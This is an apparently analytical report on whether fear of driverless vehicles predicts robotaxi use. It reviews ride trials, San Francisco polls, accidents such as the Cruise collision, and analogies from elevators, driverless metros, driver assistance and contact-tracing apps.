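Measuring the same people before and after a ride removes the selection problem within the trial, because each person is compared with themselves. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people on their first ride in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou. The trip covered about 15 kilometers of city streets in about 40 minutes.

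Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to use and pay for the service showed a clear increase only among men, of 0.69 points. The trial included only ten women, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the apparent difference between the sexes.

Two experimenters rode along in every car, and no car failed. People might trust the cars less after riding alone, or after a car stopped in the middle of a junction. The trial also had no control group. Participants who have just had a free ride from researchers may give more positive answers out of politeness, or because they can guess what the researchers hope to find.

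*The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial at a conference on automated vehicles in Florida. The researchers asked 166 people whether the technology was safe, both before and after two very short rides.

| Is the technology safe? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 13 | 7 |
| Neutral | 81 | 28 |
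| Agree | 50 | 79 |
| Strongly agree | 22 | 52 |

The share who agreed or strongly agreed rose from 43% to 79%, a large change for a route of about 200 meters. It may have been so large because half of the participants started out neutral and a smooth ride was enough to persuade them. The trial had no control group, and the attendees knew more about the technology than most people do.

*Effect of riding experience on changing opinions* (Li, Shi and Li, 2024) analyzes answers from the same event, so it is not independent evidence. The opinions concern the car when it could communicate with the traffic signal and turn it green. After the rides, on which nothing went wrong, 51 of 159 people had a more favorable opinion of the car's safety, 28 (about one in six) had a less favorable one, and 80 had the same opinion as before. Li and colleagues mention that a human sat in the driver's seat throughout,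 so the Florida rides are a weak test of how people react to a car with no one in that seat.

People can come to trust automated vehicles more without clearly changing their intention to use them. *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* describes a trial in which 85 older adults rode in an automated shuttle. Afterward, they trusted such vehicles more and were less suspicious of them. Their intention to use one also changed, but the result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the participants were drivers who never used taxis or rideshares, so they may have had little reason to take a shuttle even if they trusted it.

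Trials with other designs provide weaker evidence about exposure. In *Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2020) gave people in South Korea a ride in a "robotaxi" that a human was secretly driving behind a partition. They found that the traveling stage affected acceptance more than booking, pick-up or drop-off did. But they surveyed passengers only after the ride, so they could not measure how much anyone's attitude had changed.

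The Phoenix area's transit agency added Waymo to a subsidized travel program for older and disabled people for six months in 2019 and 2020. Stopher, Magassy and colleagues surveyed participants before, during and after this period for *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand* (2021). Participants felt safe and made trips they otherwise would not have made. However, they had volunteered, so people who were afraid of the cars could stay out. Shi and colleagues cite a pilot in Arlington, Texas, where 99% of riders felt safe, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if the other residents rode.

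### How well comfort before a ride might predict riding

The trials can be used to estimate how much weaker the link between comfort and riding would be if a survey had measured comfort before people's first ride. In the Heartbeat survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders were comfortable, a gap of 51 points. In the Florida trial, the share of people who considered the technology safe rose by 36 points. If riding increased comfort by that much, only 36% of the Heartbeat riders would have been comfortable beforehand, and the gap would have been 15 points.

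The table repeats the Bayes calculation for exposure effects of several sizes. It assumes that 7% of adults ride and that the share of non-riders who are comfortable stays at 21%.

| Increase in comfort from riding | Riders who were comfortable beforehand | Comfortable people who go on to ride | Other people who go on to ride | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 21% | 2.6% | 7.9 |
| 18 points | 54% | 16% | 4.2% | 3.9 |
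| 36 points | 36% | 11% | 5.7% | 2.0 |
| 51 points | 21% | 7% | 7% | 1.0 |

If the Florida result applied to everyone, comfortable people would be twice as likely as other people to become riders, instead of eight times as likely. Stated comfort would then be a fairly poor predictor of who becomes a rider, though it would still help a company decide whom to send a free-ride offer.

The exposure effect is probably smaller than the 36 points found in Florida, because participants there answered right after the ride, to the people who had organized it, and were asked about safety instead of comfort. The effect is unlikely to be zero, since trust increased in all of the before-and-after trials. If it were about half the Florida result, comfortable people would be about four times as likely to ride as others, but that is a guess, and none of the trials measured later bookings.

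The Los Angeles survey draws on a panel of people who are interviewed every year, and it first asked them about robotaxi use in 2026. The next wave could show whether people who rated robotaxis safe before riding were more likely to become riders. A clear answer may take several years, because only about 64 of the 1,280 respondents (5%) used robotaxis in 2026, and even if use doubled within a year, there would be only about 64 more.

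## Do fear and ridership move together over time?

Fear and ridership have not moved together nationally. Waymo's ridership grew tenfold in under two years, while most national measures of fear moved by a few points, and not always downward. In San Francisco, support for driverless cars rose with ridership, but the city's other big robotaxi company left during the same period. Some accidents have made people more afraid, but companies and regulators, not riders, made the clear cuts in service that followed.

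### Fear as a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing being forecast, as the number of building permits changes before the number of new houses. If fear were a leading indicator of robotaxi ridership, ridership would rise after fear fell.

AAA's surveys don't fit this pattern. Waymo's trips in California grew about 26-fold over two years, though from a very small base, according to The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*, which summarizes state data up to September 2025. A forecaster relying on AAA's surveys would have expected ridership to fall after the 13-point jump in fear that Telematics Wire reported for 2023.

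Fear then fell, but by far too little to explain the growth in ridership. Between AAA's 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share of drivers who were not afraid rose from 34% to 39%, an increase of about 15%. Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold between May 2024 and April 2025. Even if only unafraid people ride, rides per unafraid person must have more than quadrupled. Extra cars and larger service areas could explain that increase.

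Other measures got worse while ridership grew. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that drivers' trust in Level 4 and Level 5 cars to avoid crashes fell, as did their comfort with robotaxis. It also compared the answers of 316 drivers who took the survey in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Each time, they chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable with in their own car if cost were no barrier.

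Of the drivers who first chose Level 4, 57% later chose a lower level. Some of that drop would be expected even without a loss of confidence, because people near the top of a scale have little room to move up and anyone who answers a bit randomly will tend to drift toward the middle. Counting movement in both directions is more informative. The foundation's percentages imply that 54 of the 316 drivers switched from Levels 4 and 5 to a lower level and 27 switched to them, so the total fell from 107 to 80. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The drivers' preferences moved in the opposite direction from ridership, though these drivers don't represent the whole country and were thinking about owning a car rather than hailing one.

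Ridership can't have had much effect on national opinion either. Pew Research Center counted 5% of adults as riders. Even if riding had shifted their views by 36 points, as it did in the Florida trial, national opinion would have moved by less than two points, which most polls couldn't detect.

So fear has been a poor leading indicator of ridership, although it may still have affected demand in ways that supply limits hid.

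### How opinion changed in San Francisco

National averages could hide large changes in the few cities where people see robotaxis every day. The best evidence comes from San Francisco. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls that asked voters there whether they supported or opposed allowing driverless vehicles to operate on the city's roads and carry passengers.

| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 |
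|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |
| **Total support** | **44%** | **67%** |
| **Total oppose** | **51%** | **29%** |

The first poll included 458 voters and the second 802. Given their margins of error, support rose by 23 points, give or take about six, so chance can't explain the change.

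GrowSF is an advocacy group that endorses candidates. Its *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) urges the city government to embrace innovation and includes a tool for emailing the Board of Supervisors. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, since the question is neutral and the same firm ran both polls by the same methods. But GrowSF can choose which results to publicize. Its *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023) covers homelessness, crime, schools and transit but omits the question about driverless cars, on which most voters disagreed with the position GrowSF later took.

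A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the result. In a 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll, 54% of the city's moderates but only 25% of its progressives called self-driving cars a good thing. With a gap of that size, raising the share of moderates in the second GrowSF poll by ten points and lowering the share of progressives by ten would have increased support by only about three points.

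GrowSF's conclusion that the "most vocal critics" have been won over is partly right. Total opposition fell by 22 points, but only 16% of voters were "somewhat opposed" in 2023. Even if all of them had stopped opposing the cars, about six points of the fall must have come from people who had been strongly opposed. This estimate assumes that the electorate stayed the same and ignores sampling error, which is also about six points. The other strong opponents may have only softened to "somewhat opposed".

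In the *Chronicle*'s poll, reported in an article republished by the trade magazine Mass Transit, 42% of 1,077 registered voters called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. GrowSF didn't offer "mixed" as an answer, so the two polls don't show that support dropped from 67% to 42%. Among people who took a side, 70% were favorable in both polls, compared with 46% in September 2023. The match could be a coincidence, since people with mixed feelings might split differently if they had to choose. But the *Chronicle*'s poll gives no sign that opinion had turned against the cars.

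### Whether opinion led or followed

Ridership grew much faster than support between GrowSF's two polls. Hubbard reports 1.53 million Waymo rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, which implies about 1.02 million in September 2025. Dividing that by the 26-fold growth gives about 39,000 rides in September 2023. CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025) gives 876,000 for May 2025, two months before the second poll. Rides had therefore grown to about 22 times the September 2023 figure, while support grew by about half. The ride counts cover the whole state, including Los Angeles, so ridership in San Francisco alone may have grown more slowly.

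Ridership could grow without public opinion improving first. About half of San Francisco's voters opposed driverless service in September 2023, yet Waymo had a waitlist in the city until mid-2024.

It is harder to tell whether opinion followed ridership, because two polls 22 months apart can't show when the change happened. If support jumped in late 2023 and then stayed level, the change came before most of the growth in rides. If support rose steadily, or mostly in 2025, exposure to the cars would be a better explanation. A poll from mid-2024 with the same question would help a lot in telling these apart.

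Rides probably don't explain the whole change. If each first ride had the effect seen in the Florida trial, about 64% of the city's voters would have had to take one between the two polls to raise support by 23 points. That seems high, even for San Francisco. People may also have changed their minds after sharing the streets with the cars or hearing about a friend's ride. When GrowSF asked supporters in 2025 to explain their view, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers and 18% called the service dependable or efficient. These answers fit an exposure effect, but without comparable answers from 2023, they don't show what changed.

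The departure of Cruise, a rival company owned by General Motors, is another explanation. In September 2023, both Cruise and Waymo were running driverless cars in San Francisco. Activists were disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and GrowSF says that Cruise incidents contributed to people's skepticism. Cruise was gone by the end of the year, so voters in the first poll were judging two fleets, while those in the second were mostly judging Waymo's. Some voters may have liked Waymo all along and become more favorable to "driverless vehicles" only because Cruise's cars, which they disliked, were gone.

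Americans as a whole were not becoming more comfortable with robotaxis during these years, which suggests that the 23-point rise in San Francisco had a local cause rather than reflecting a general improvement in the technology's reputation. But exposure to robotaxis and Cruise's exit were both especially noticeable in San Francisco, so comparing the city with the country can't separate their effects. Polls from a city that gained Waymo but never had Cruise could separate them.

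### What happened after accidents

AAA's Greg Brannon said that "any incident involving an autonomous vehicle is likely to shake consumer trust" (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018). If he is right and fear affects ridership, the link should be easiest to see after accidents, when fear changes quickly but the number of cars usually doesn't.

The table compares four incidents. The first two rows use AAA's question about being afraid to ride, and the third uses YouGov's question about being worried, so the level in the third row isn't comparable with those in the first two.

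| Incident | Fear before | Fear after | Use afterward | Who cut service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber death, March 2018 | 63% (late 2017) | 73% (spring 2018) | Hardly any public service existed | Uber and Arizona's governor |
| Cruise collision, October 2023 | 68% (2023) | 66% (2024) | Cruise's rides fell to zero, Waymo's grew | California's regulator and Cruise |
| San Francisco power outage, December 2025 | 75% (September 2025) | 69% (May 2026) | California rides kept growing until April | Waymo, for about a day |
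| Flood recall, 2026 | No clear comparison | No clear comparison | Summer dip, then a record in September | Waymo recalled its own cars |

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Many news reports called the car driverless, though it had a safety driver at the wheel. AAA later found that fear had risen by ten percentage points among all drivers and by 15 points among millennials, from 49% to 64%. A Tesla driver also died in a crash that month, so the Uber death may not account for the whole increase.

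*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* shows that most of the increase in fear lasted at least a year, but fear stayed below its level in early 2017, before the crash.

Almost nobody could use a driverless taxi in 2018, so riders could hardly react. Uber stopped its road tests, and Arizona's governor barred it from resuming them there. The crash is good evidence that answers to AAA's question change with the news, but we can't tell from it whether frightened customers stop riding.

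In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped its service nationwide. According to Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2025), Waymo was the only company authorized to run paid robotaxis in the state from 2024 onward.

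AAA's first survey after the collision found slightly less fear than the one before it; the 13-point jump had come earlier. Perhaps people who would be frightened by such an accident were already afraid, or the effect had faded by the time AAA asked. GrowSF's first poll ended about two weeks before the collision, so it couldn't measure any reaction.

This is the best of the four cases for observing riders, because San Franciscans frightened by Cruise could still choose whether to ride with Waymo. The Overhead Wire's figures imply that Waymo's California trips grew almost ninefold between September 2023 and September 2024. Some of the new passengers were probably former Cruise customers. Other people may have stopped riding, but new riders more than replaced them.

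**The power outage.** On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure may count some cars more than once, since Waymo's entire fleet, spread across five metropolitan areas, had just over 2,500 cars (Republic World, 2025). People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars blocked emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

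Waymo suspended service across the city and resumed it the next evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). The state utilities commission looked into the stalls, and city supervisors held a hearing in March, but neither took the cars off the road.

Demand seems to have held up after the outage. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million trip requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, 40% more than in the previous quarter. Requests are a better measure of demand than completed rides because they include people who couldn't get a car. But only the last 11 days of that quarter came after the outage, so the following months are more informative. The state's weekly rides grew more than five times as much in January as in March. If the outage had frightened riders away, growth would more likely have been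 weakest right after it.

An outage like this may also be a poor test of fear. Stalled cars block other drivers and endanger anyone waiting for an ambulance, but a passenger might find a car that stops when its software can't handle a situation annoying rather than frightening. The outage could therefore make people less willing to allow robotaxis without making them less willing to ride in one.

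In 2026, a Waymo drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, almost its whole fleet. A recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road, because companies can often fix a software fault remotely.

The *Chronicle* published its poll the month after the recall, and favorable answers outnumbered negative ones by more than two to one. However, some of the interviews may have been done before the recall, and events in San Antonio may have mattered less to people in San Francisco. The freeway pause explains that summer's dip in California ridership better than the recall does, although the recall could also have contributed slightly.

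Regulators have continued to react more strongly than riders. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the incidents behind California's freeway ban in November caused no collisions or injuries. In the same article, MIT researcher Bryan Reimer argues that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. He may be right about the wider public, but Waymo's existing customers were still taking more than half a million rides a week, so they evidently don't demand perfection.

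### When fear did change travel

Fear can make people abandon a form of transportation they already use. The best-known example is the fall in air travel after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) attributes the fall to *dread risk*, the fear of unlikely events that kill many people at once. Passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% fewer in November and 12% fewer in December.

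Gigerenzer argued that many of these people drove instead, and that some died as a result. His argument has three steps.

1. Americans flew less after the attacks.
2. They drove more. Before the attacks, driving in 2001 was running 0.9% above the previous year. In the last three months of the year it was 2.8% above, and on rural interstates, which people use for long trips, the increase went from 1% to 5.2%. Growth fell back after about a year.
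3. More people died on the roads. Over the next 12 months there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than in an average year from 1996 to 2000, after a small adjustment for how 2001 had started. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers killed on the four planes.

The first step, the fall in flying, is the most secure. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a reanalysis by Su and colleagues that confirmed this step but rejected the other two, that people drove more and that the extra driving caused more deaths. Between 1970 and 2004, Americans drove an average of 2.91% more each year, so an increase of 2.8% in late 2001 would have been normal. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in traffic deaths only in the Northeast, where driving had not increased significantly. They suggested that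 the stress of the attacks had made people there drive worse.

Much of this disagreement is about the baseline. If driving would otherwise have kept growing by 0.9%, about two thirds of the increase is unexplained, but if it would have grown by 2.91%, none of it is. Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with state-level data showing that driving rose by 27.2 miles per person per month in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the previous five years. The increase was more closely related to how many highways and cars a state had than to its distance from New York. This pattern fits people switching from planes to cars better than it fits stress.

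Su and colleagues also looked only at the last three months of 2001, whereas about four fifths of the extra crashes Gigerenzer estimated happened in the following nine months. So their result doesn't refute his estimate for the full year. But a longer period leaves more time for something else to raise the number of crashes.

*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to Gigerenzer's first paper on the subject, raises a different problem, the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National totals can't show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. The estimate of 1,595 deaths is therefore much less certain than the fall in air travel.

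Even the fall in air travel wasn't purely due to fear, because the economy was in recession and new security checks made flying slower. The effect of fear is easier to isolate after the London bombings of July 2005. Ayton and colleagues used earlier trends to predict how many people would have traveled without the attacks. In the nine months after the bombings, Londoners made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than predicted, and a survey of main roads counted 10.6% more cyclists. The Underground was running normally again by early August, so a shortage of trains can't explain most of the drop. Cycling casualties in the second half of the year were 214 above the predicted number, while car casualties didn't increase.

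After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, people took fewer trains for about two months, but they didn't drive more. In all three countries, fear seems to have made people use the attacked form of transportation less, and what they did instead depended on what was available.

Robotaxi riders would find it even easier to switch, since most can order an Uber on the same phone, yet a similar reaction is hard to find in the robotaxi data. The obvious reason is that no robotaxi accident has killed large numbers of people. Another is that most people who are nervous about robotaxis have never been customers, so an accident can't make them stop riding. By contrast, nearly everyone who travels long distances flies, including people who are nervous about it.

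Rapid growth could also hide a moderate reaction. Waymo's California trips grew by an average of 15% a month. If an accident had driven away 7% of riders in an average month, the same share as in London, trips would still have risen by about 7% (1.15 × 0.93 ≈ 1.07). A 20% loss, like the one in air travel in October 2001, would have made trips fall by 8%. The state's data therefore make a lasting reaction on the scale of September 11 very unlikely, but they don't rule out one the size of London's. As Waymo's growth slows, the effect of the next serious accident should be easier to see.

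## Did attitudes foretell the uptake of other automated machines?

Robotaxis have carried large numbers of paying passengers for only a few years. Driverless trains and elevators without operators have been around much longer, so their histories might show what eventually happens to public unease. Both became common despite people's doubts, but passengers had little say. When use was optional, as with driver assistance and the contact-tracing apps of 2020, many people who liked the idea never used the system.

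### Elevators without operators

Elevators are the usual example of a fear of automation that faded. In New Hampshire Public Radio's (2015) version, the driverless elevator arrived in 1900, and people hated it and walked back out when they saw no operator. Then a 1945 strike by New York's operators brought the city to a halt and cost it $100 million in taxes. The story is usually told to show that people got over their fear once they had a reason to.

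According to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the first such elevators date from the 1890s and served private homes and small apartment buildings. Homeowners bought them for their own use, so some people were willing to ride alone from the start. Answering one button at a time is good enough for a house, but an office tower needs several cars working together to handle the morning rush, and automatic systems that could coordinate them well became available only around 1950. This technical limit could explain much of the half-century delay even if nobody had been afraid.

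The strike didn't end the job of elevator operator quickly either. By the union's count, New York still had 35,000 operators in 1950, five years after the strike, and the number fell by about 9% a year to 10,000 in 1963. The strike may well have persuaded building owners to order automatic elevators, which take years to install, but rising wages and better controls gave them the same incentive. In any case, the strike is evidence about owners' fear of another strike.

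Evidence about passengers is almost entirely anecdotal. Modern opinion polling began in the 1930s, so nobody measured how many people were afraid in 1900, and pollsters in the 1940s and 1950s don't seem to have asked. A historian describes people walking back out, but there is no count of how many did so or how many returned the next day.

Some of the fear also remained after the operators were gone. In 1963, some young women in New York refused to board an empty automatic elevator and waited until about half a dozen people were inside. They seem to have been worried about crime, since an operator had also been a witness. They still took the elevator, but their fear affected when they rode and with whom.

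Someone with a job on the twentieth floor had little choice about riding an automatic elevator, because the landlord chose the elevator and the only alternative was the stairs. Even if 90% of office workers had told a pollster they were afraid, they would have taken about as many rides. The history of elevators therefore shows that people will ride in a machine they distrust when they have no good alternative, but it can't show how quickly the distrust went away.

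### Driverless metros

At GoA4, the highest grade of railway automation, a train runs with no staff aboard. Europe's Rail (2026) notes that driverless passenger trains have mostly been city metros and short people movers, such as those at airports, while driverless heavy rail is still largely limited to freight and trials.

| Date | GoA4 metro lines worldwide |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | 1,026 km |
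| 2023 | 1,686 km |
| 2025 | Over 2,300 km |

The first figure comes from the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) by UITP, the international association of public transport operators, the second from Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, and the third from RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*. The driverless network has more than doubled in seven years, but it made up only 9% of all metro track in 2023.

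UITP had expected the length of automated metro lines to triple by 2023, to about 3,100 km, but the actual total was a little over half of that. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported an older UITP forecast that proved nearly right. The forecast of tripling was based on confirmed projects and failed because they ran late, so passengers' attitudes aren't needed to explain the error.

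Driverless metros have attracted many passengers. Dubai's carried 275.4 million people in 2024, or about 750,000 a day, according to ITU's *Dubai's self-driving transport strategy*. Waymo carries about 700,000 people a week, at 500,000 rides and 1.4 passengers per ride. Riyadh's new metro had nearly two million passengers in its first week, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros*.

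Stated comfort was much lower than this might suggest. London Loves Business' *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* describes a survey, conducted for the law firm Kennedys around 2019, that asked people in six places about several kinds of automated transport.

| Somewhat or very comfortable with | Driverless trains | Driverless taxis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58% | 29% | 29 points |
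| Hong Kong | 32% | 15% | 17 points |
| Australia | 36% | 25% | 11 points |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 23% | 8 points |
| China | 59% | 55% | 4 points |
| United States | 28% | 25% | 3 points |

Fewer than a third of people in Hong Kong said they were comfortable with driverless trains, though the city had been running some since 2005. In Britain, the Docklands Light Railway had carried Londoners without a driver in a cab since 1987. Some of the other respondents may have been neutral or unaware that they were already using the technology. Anyone who used the British answers to forecast ridership on the Docklands line would have been badly wrong.

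The difference column compares the same people's feelings about two technologies, which removes any national habit of giving positive answers. The difference is largest in Singapore, which has had driverless metro lines since 2003, and smallest in the United States. RATP Dev counts only about 120 km of driverless metro in all of North America, most of it in Canada. Riding in driverless trains may make people comfortable with them, although China has about 1,000 km, more than any other country, and a difference of only four points. The Chinese respondents were comfortable with nearly everything, including pilotless aircraft (50%, compared with 13% to 18% elsewhere), which leaves less room for a difference.

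The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that American drivers have also become more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways since 2019. Few of them can have ridden in one outside an airport, so things other than experience also change people's answers.

The newest survey is more favorable. In July 2026, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, but most were uncomfortable with self-driving cars. This does not show a rise from the 31% in the Kennedys survey, because that survey covered the whole country and used a different question. The preference for staff also shows that passengers distinguish driverless trains from unstaffed ones. Trains on the Docklands line are driverless but have an attendant.

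RATP Dev argues that passengers now expect driverless metros rather than merely accept them, and care more about short waits and regular service than about the missing driver. This could be true of Paris, but the company makes its money running metros, and its study relies on interviews with more than thirty people in the industry. One of them, Veronica Vanterpool of the engineering firm AECOM, said people in the US can feel a bit insecure on a driverless metro because no staff are present.

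### Whether metro passengers have a choice

Metro passengers have more choice than elevator passengers because they can take a bus, drive or use another line. But a metro is often much faster than other transport, and cities rarely run two metro lines along the same route.

RATP, the Paris transit operator, converted Line 1, one of its busiest, to driverless running without major interruptions to traffic. For about a year from late 2011, trains with and without drivers shared the track, so a nervous passenger could have let a driverless train go and waited a few minutes for one with a driver. Apparently nobody counted the passengers who did this, although a count would have been an almost perfect test of whether fear affects behavior, since both kinds of train had the same route, fare and speed.

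RATP (2016) reported instead that 98% of passengers were satisfied. That is the operator's own figure, and it would exclude people who were frightened enough to stop using the line. There can't have been very many of them, though, or the line would have emptied.

### Driver assistance

Driver assistance should be a better test, because drivers pay for it and can switch much of it off. AAA's early 2016 survey found that most American drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, and that 61% wanted at least one of four assistance features on their next car: automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, self-parking or lane keeping. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) also reports that, of those who didn't want any, 84% trusted their own driving more and 60% thought the technology too new and unproven, but 57% didn't want to pay extra and 45% found it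 annoying.

We can't tell how many of the 61% followed through, because AAA didn't survey them again. Later that month, twenty carmakers agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new American cars by 2022. A driver who told AAA that the technology was unproven and then bought a new car in 2023 almost certainly got it anyway, so sales of that feature can't show whether the survey was a good forecast.

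Whether drivers leave a feature on is more informative. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (2018), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues at IIHS checked the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Systems that warn of a collision or brake to prevent one were on in 93% of the cars that had them, compared with 51% for lane-keeping and lane-departure systems.

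AAA's survey would have suggested the opposite order.

| Feature | Owners who trusted it (AAA, 2016) | Non-owners who trusted it (AAA, 2016) | Cars with it switched on (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping or lane-departure warning | 84% | 50% | 51% |
| Automatic emergency braking or collision warning | 71% | 44% | 93% |

If the two samples represent the same kind of driver, at least 33% of owners trusted a lane system that they had turned off, because the share who trusted it and the share who turned it off add up to 133% (84% plus 49%). They probably turned it off because it annoyed them. Emergency braking does nothing on most trips, while a lane system may beep every time the driver drifts toward a line. When IIHS repeated the check several years later, nearly nine in ten lane systems were on. By then many of them nudged the wheel or vibrated instead of beeping, which probably explains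 more of the increase than any change in trust.

AAA took the difference between owners and non-owners as a sign that experience builds trust. That may be true, but a selection effect is also likely, as with robotaxi riders. People who already trusted the features were presumably more willing to pay for them.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the closest of these products to a robotaxi, though the driver has to watch the road throughout. In October 2025, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that about 12% of the company's cars had a paid version. Tesla buyers chose a brand known for automation, so the share would surely be lower among drivers in general. The 12% also includes people who bought the package years ago and may seldom turn it on.

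Tesla offered American owners a free month of the system in the spring of 2024, but YipitData estimated from payment records that only about 2% of those who tried it went on to pay. The price was $99 a month, so many of them could have liked the system but found it poor value. No public survey seems to have asked Tesla owners in advance whether they would subscribe, so neither the 2% nor the 12% can be compared with stated intentions.

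The evidence on hands-free highway systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, has a similar gap. GM has included several years of Super Cruise in the price of a new car, so owners first decide whether to pay for it separately when that period ends. The companies tend to publicize the number of equipped cars or the distance driven hands-free. The distance shows that some owners use the system, but a forecaster would want to know what share of owners renew and what the same owners said about the system when they bought the car.

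### Contact-tracing apps

People rode elevators and metros despite their doubts. By contrast, most people said they would install a contact-tracing app during the COVID-19 pandemic, but most didn't. These apps used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close to each other and alerted users who had been near someone infected.

Altmann, Milsom and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States about a COVID-19 contact-tracing app in March and April 2020, before any of those countries had one. About three quarters said they would definitely or probably install it, with large majorities in all five countries (*Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, 2020).

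| Country | App | Uptake in 2020 | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | StopCovid | 1.9 million downloads in three weeks | 3% |
| Italy | Immuni | About 10 million downloads by early December | 17% |
| Germany | Corona-Warn-App | About 18 million downloads by late September | 22% |
| England and Wales | NHS COVID-19 | About 16.5 million regular users in the autumn | 28% |

The United States never had a national app, and many states had none, so Americans who had said they would install one might not have had one available.

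Download counts overstate how many people use an app. Of the 1.9 million French people who downloaded StopCovid in its first three weeks, 460,000 had already removed it, and the app had warned only 14 people of contact with an infected user. The British figure is a better measure of use because Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues counted regular users in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (2021).

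However, the gap looks larger than it was because of the denominators used. About a fifth of the population of England and Wales was under 16 and too young to use the app, so about 35% of those old enough used it regularly. Some of the rest had no suitable phone.

A forecaster who corrected the British survey answers for the usual gap between intention and behavior would have come fairly close to the actual result. In Sheeran's median study, 53% of people who intended to act did so, as did 7% of those who didn't intend to. Applying those rates to the 75% who were willing and the 25% who weren't gives about 42%, which is a little above the British result and far below 75%. The survey answers were therefore about as unreliable as stated intentions normally are.

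The correction would have failed in the other countries. Even allowing for children, uptake was about 26% in Germany and 20% in Italy, and tiny in France. The French government had rejected the system that Apple and Google built for these apps, so its app, StopCovid, worked poorly on iPhones. No survey from April could have taken that into account. A few months later the government replaced StopCovid with another app, which did much better.

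Several things could explain why people were much keener in the spring than in the summer. The survey took place during the first wave, when many respondents were under lockdown, and the apps came out after infections had fallen. Saying yes also let people look like good citizens without having to do anything. The apps mostly protected others, and the most likely consequence of installing one was an instruction to stay at home.

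The German government's app provides some of the best evidence on actual use, because Munzert, Selb and colleagues combined a survey with tracking data from respondents' phones (*Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*, 2021). In a randomized experiment, videos that explained the app or appealed to people's sense of duty had very little effect on uptake, but small payments raised it a lot. Many of the people who hadn't installed the app therefore had no strong objection to it but hadn't had enough reason to install it.

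Singapore's TraceTogether app was voluntary at first, and uptake was moderate. The government then announced that people would need the app, or a small token that did the same job, to enter places such as shopping malls, and participation passed 70% in December 2020. Singaporeans' attitudes toward the app probably didn't improve enough in a few months to explain the increase.

### Who chose the system

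The table sorts these cases, along with robotaxis, by three features that might explain how well attitudes predicted use.

| System | Did users choose it? | Could they try it cheaply? | Familiar alternative | Attitude beforehand | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operatorless elevators | No, building owners did | Yes | Stairs | Fear, by anecdote only | Nearly universal |
| Driverless metros | No, transit authorities did | Yes, for a normal fare | Bus, car or another line | About 30% comfortable in the UK, US and Hong Kong | High wherever cities built them |
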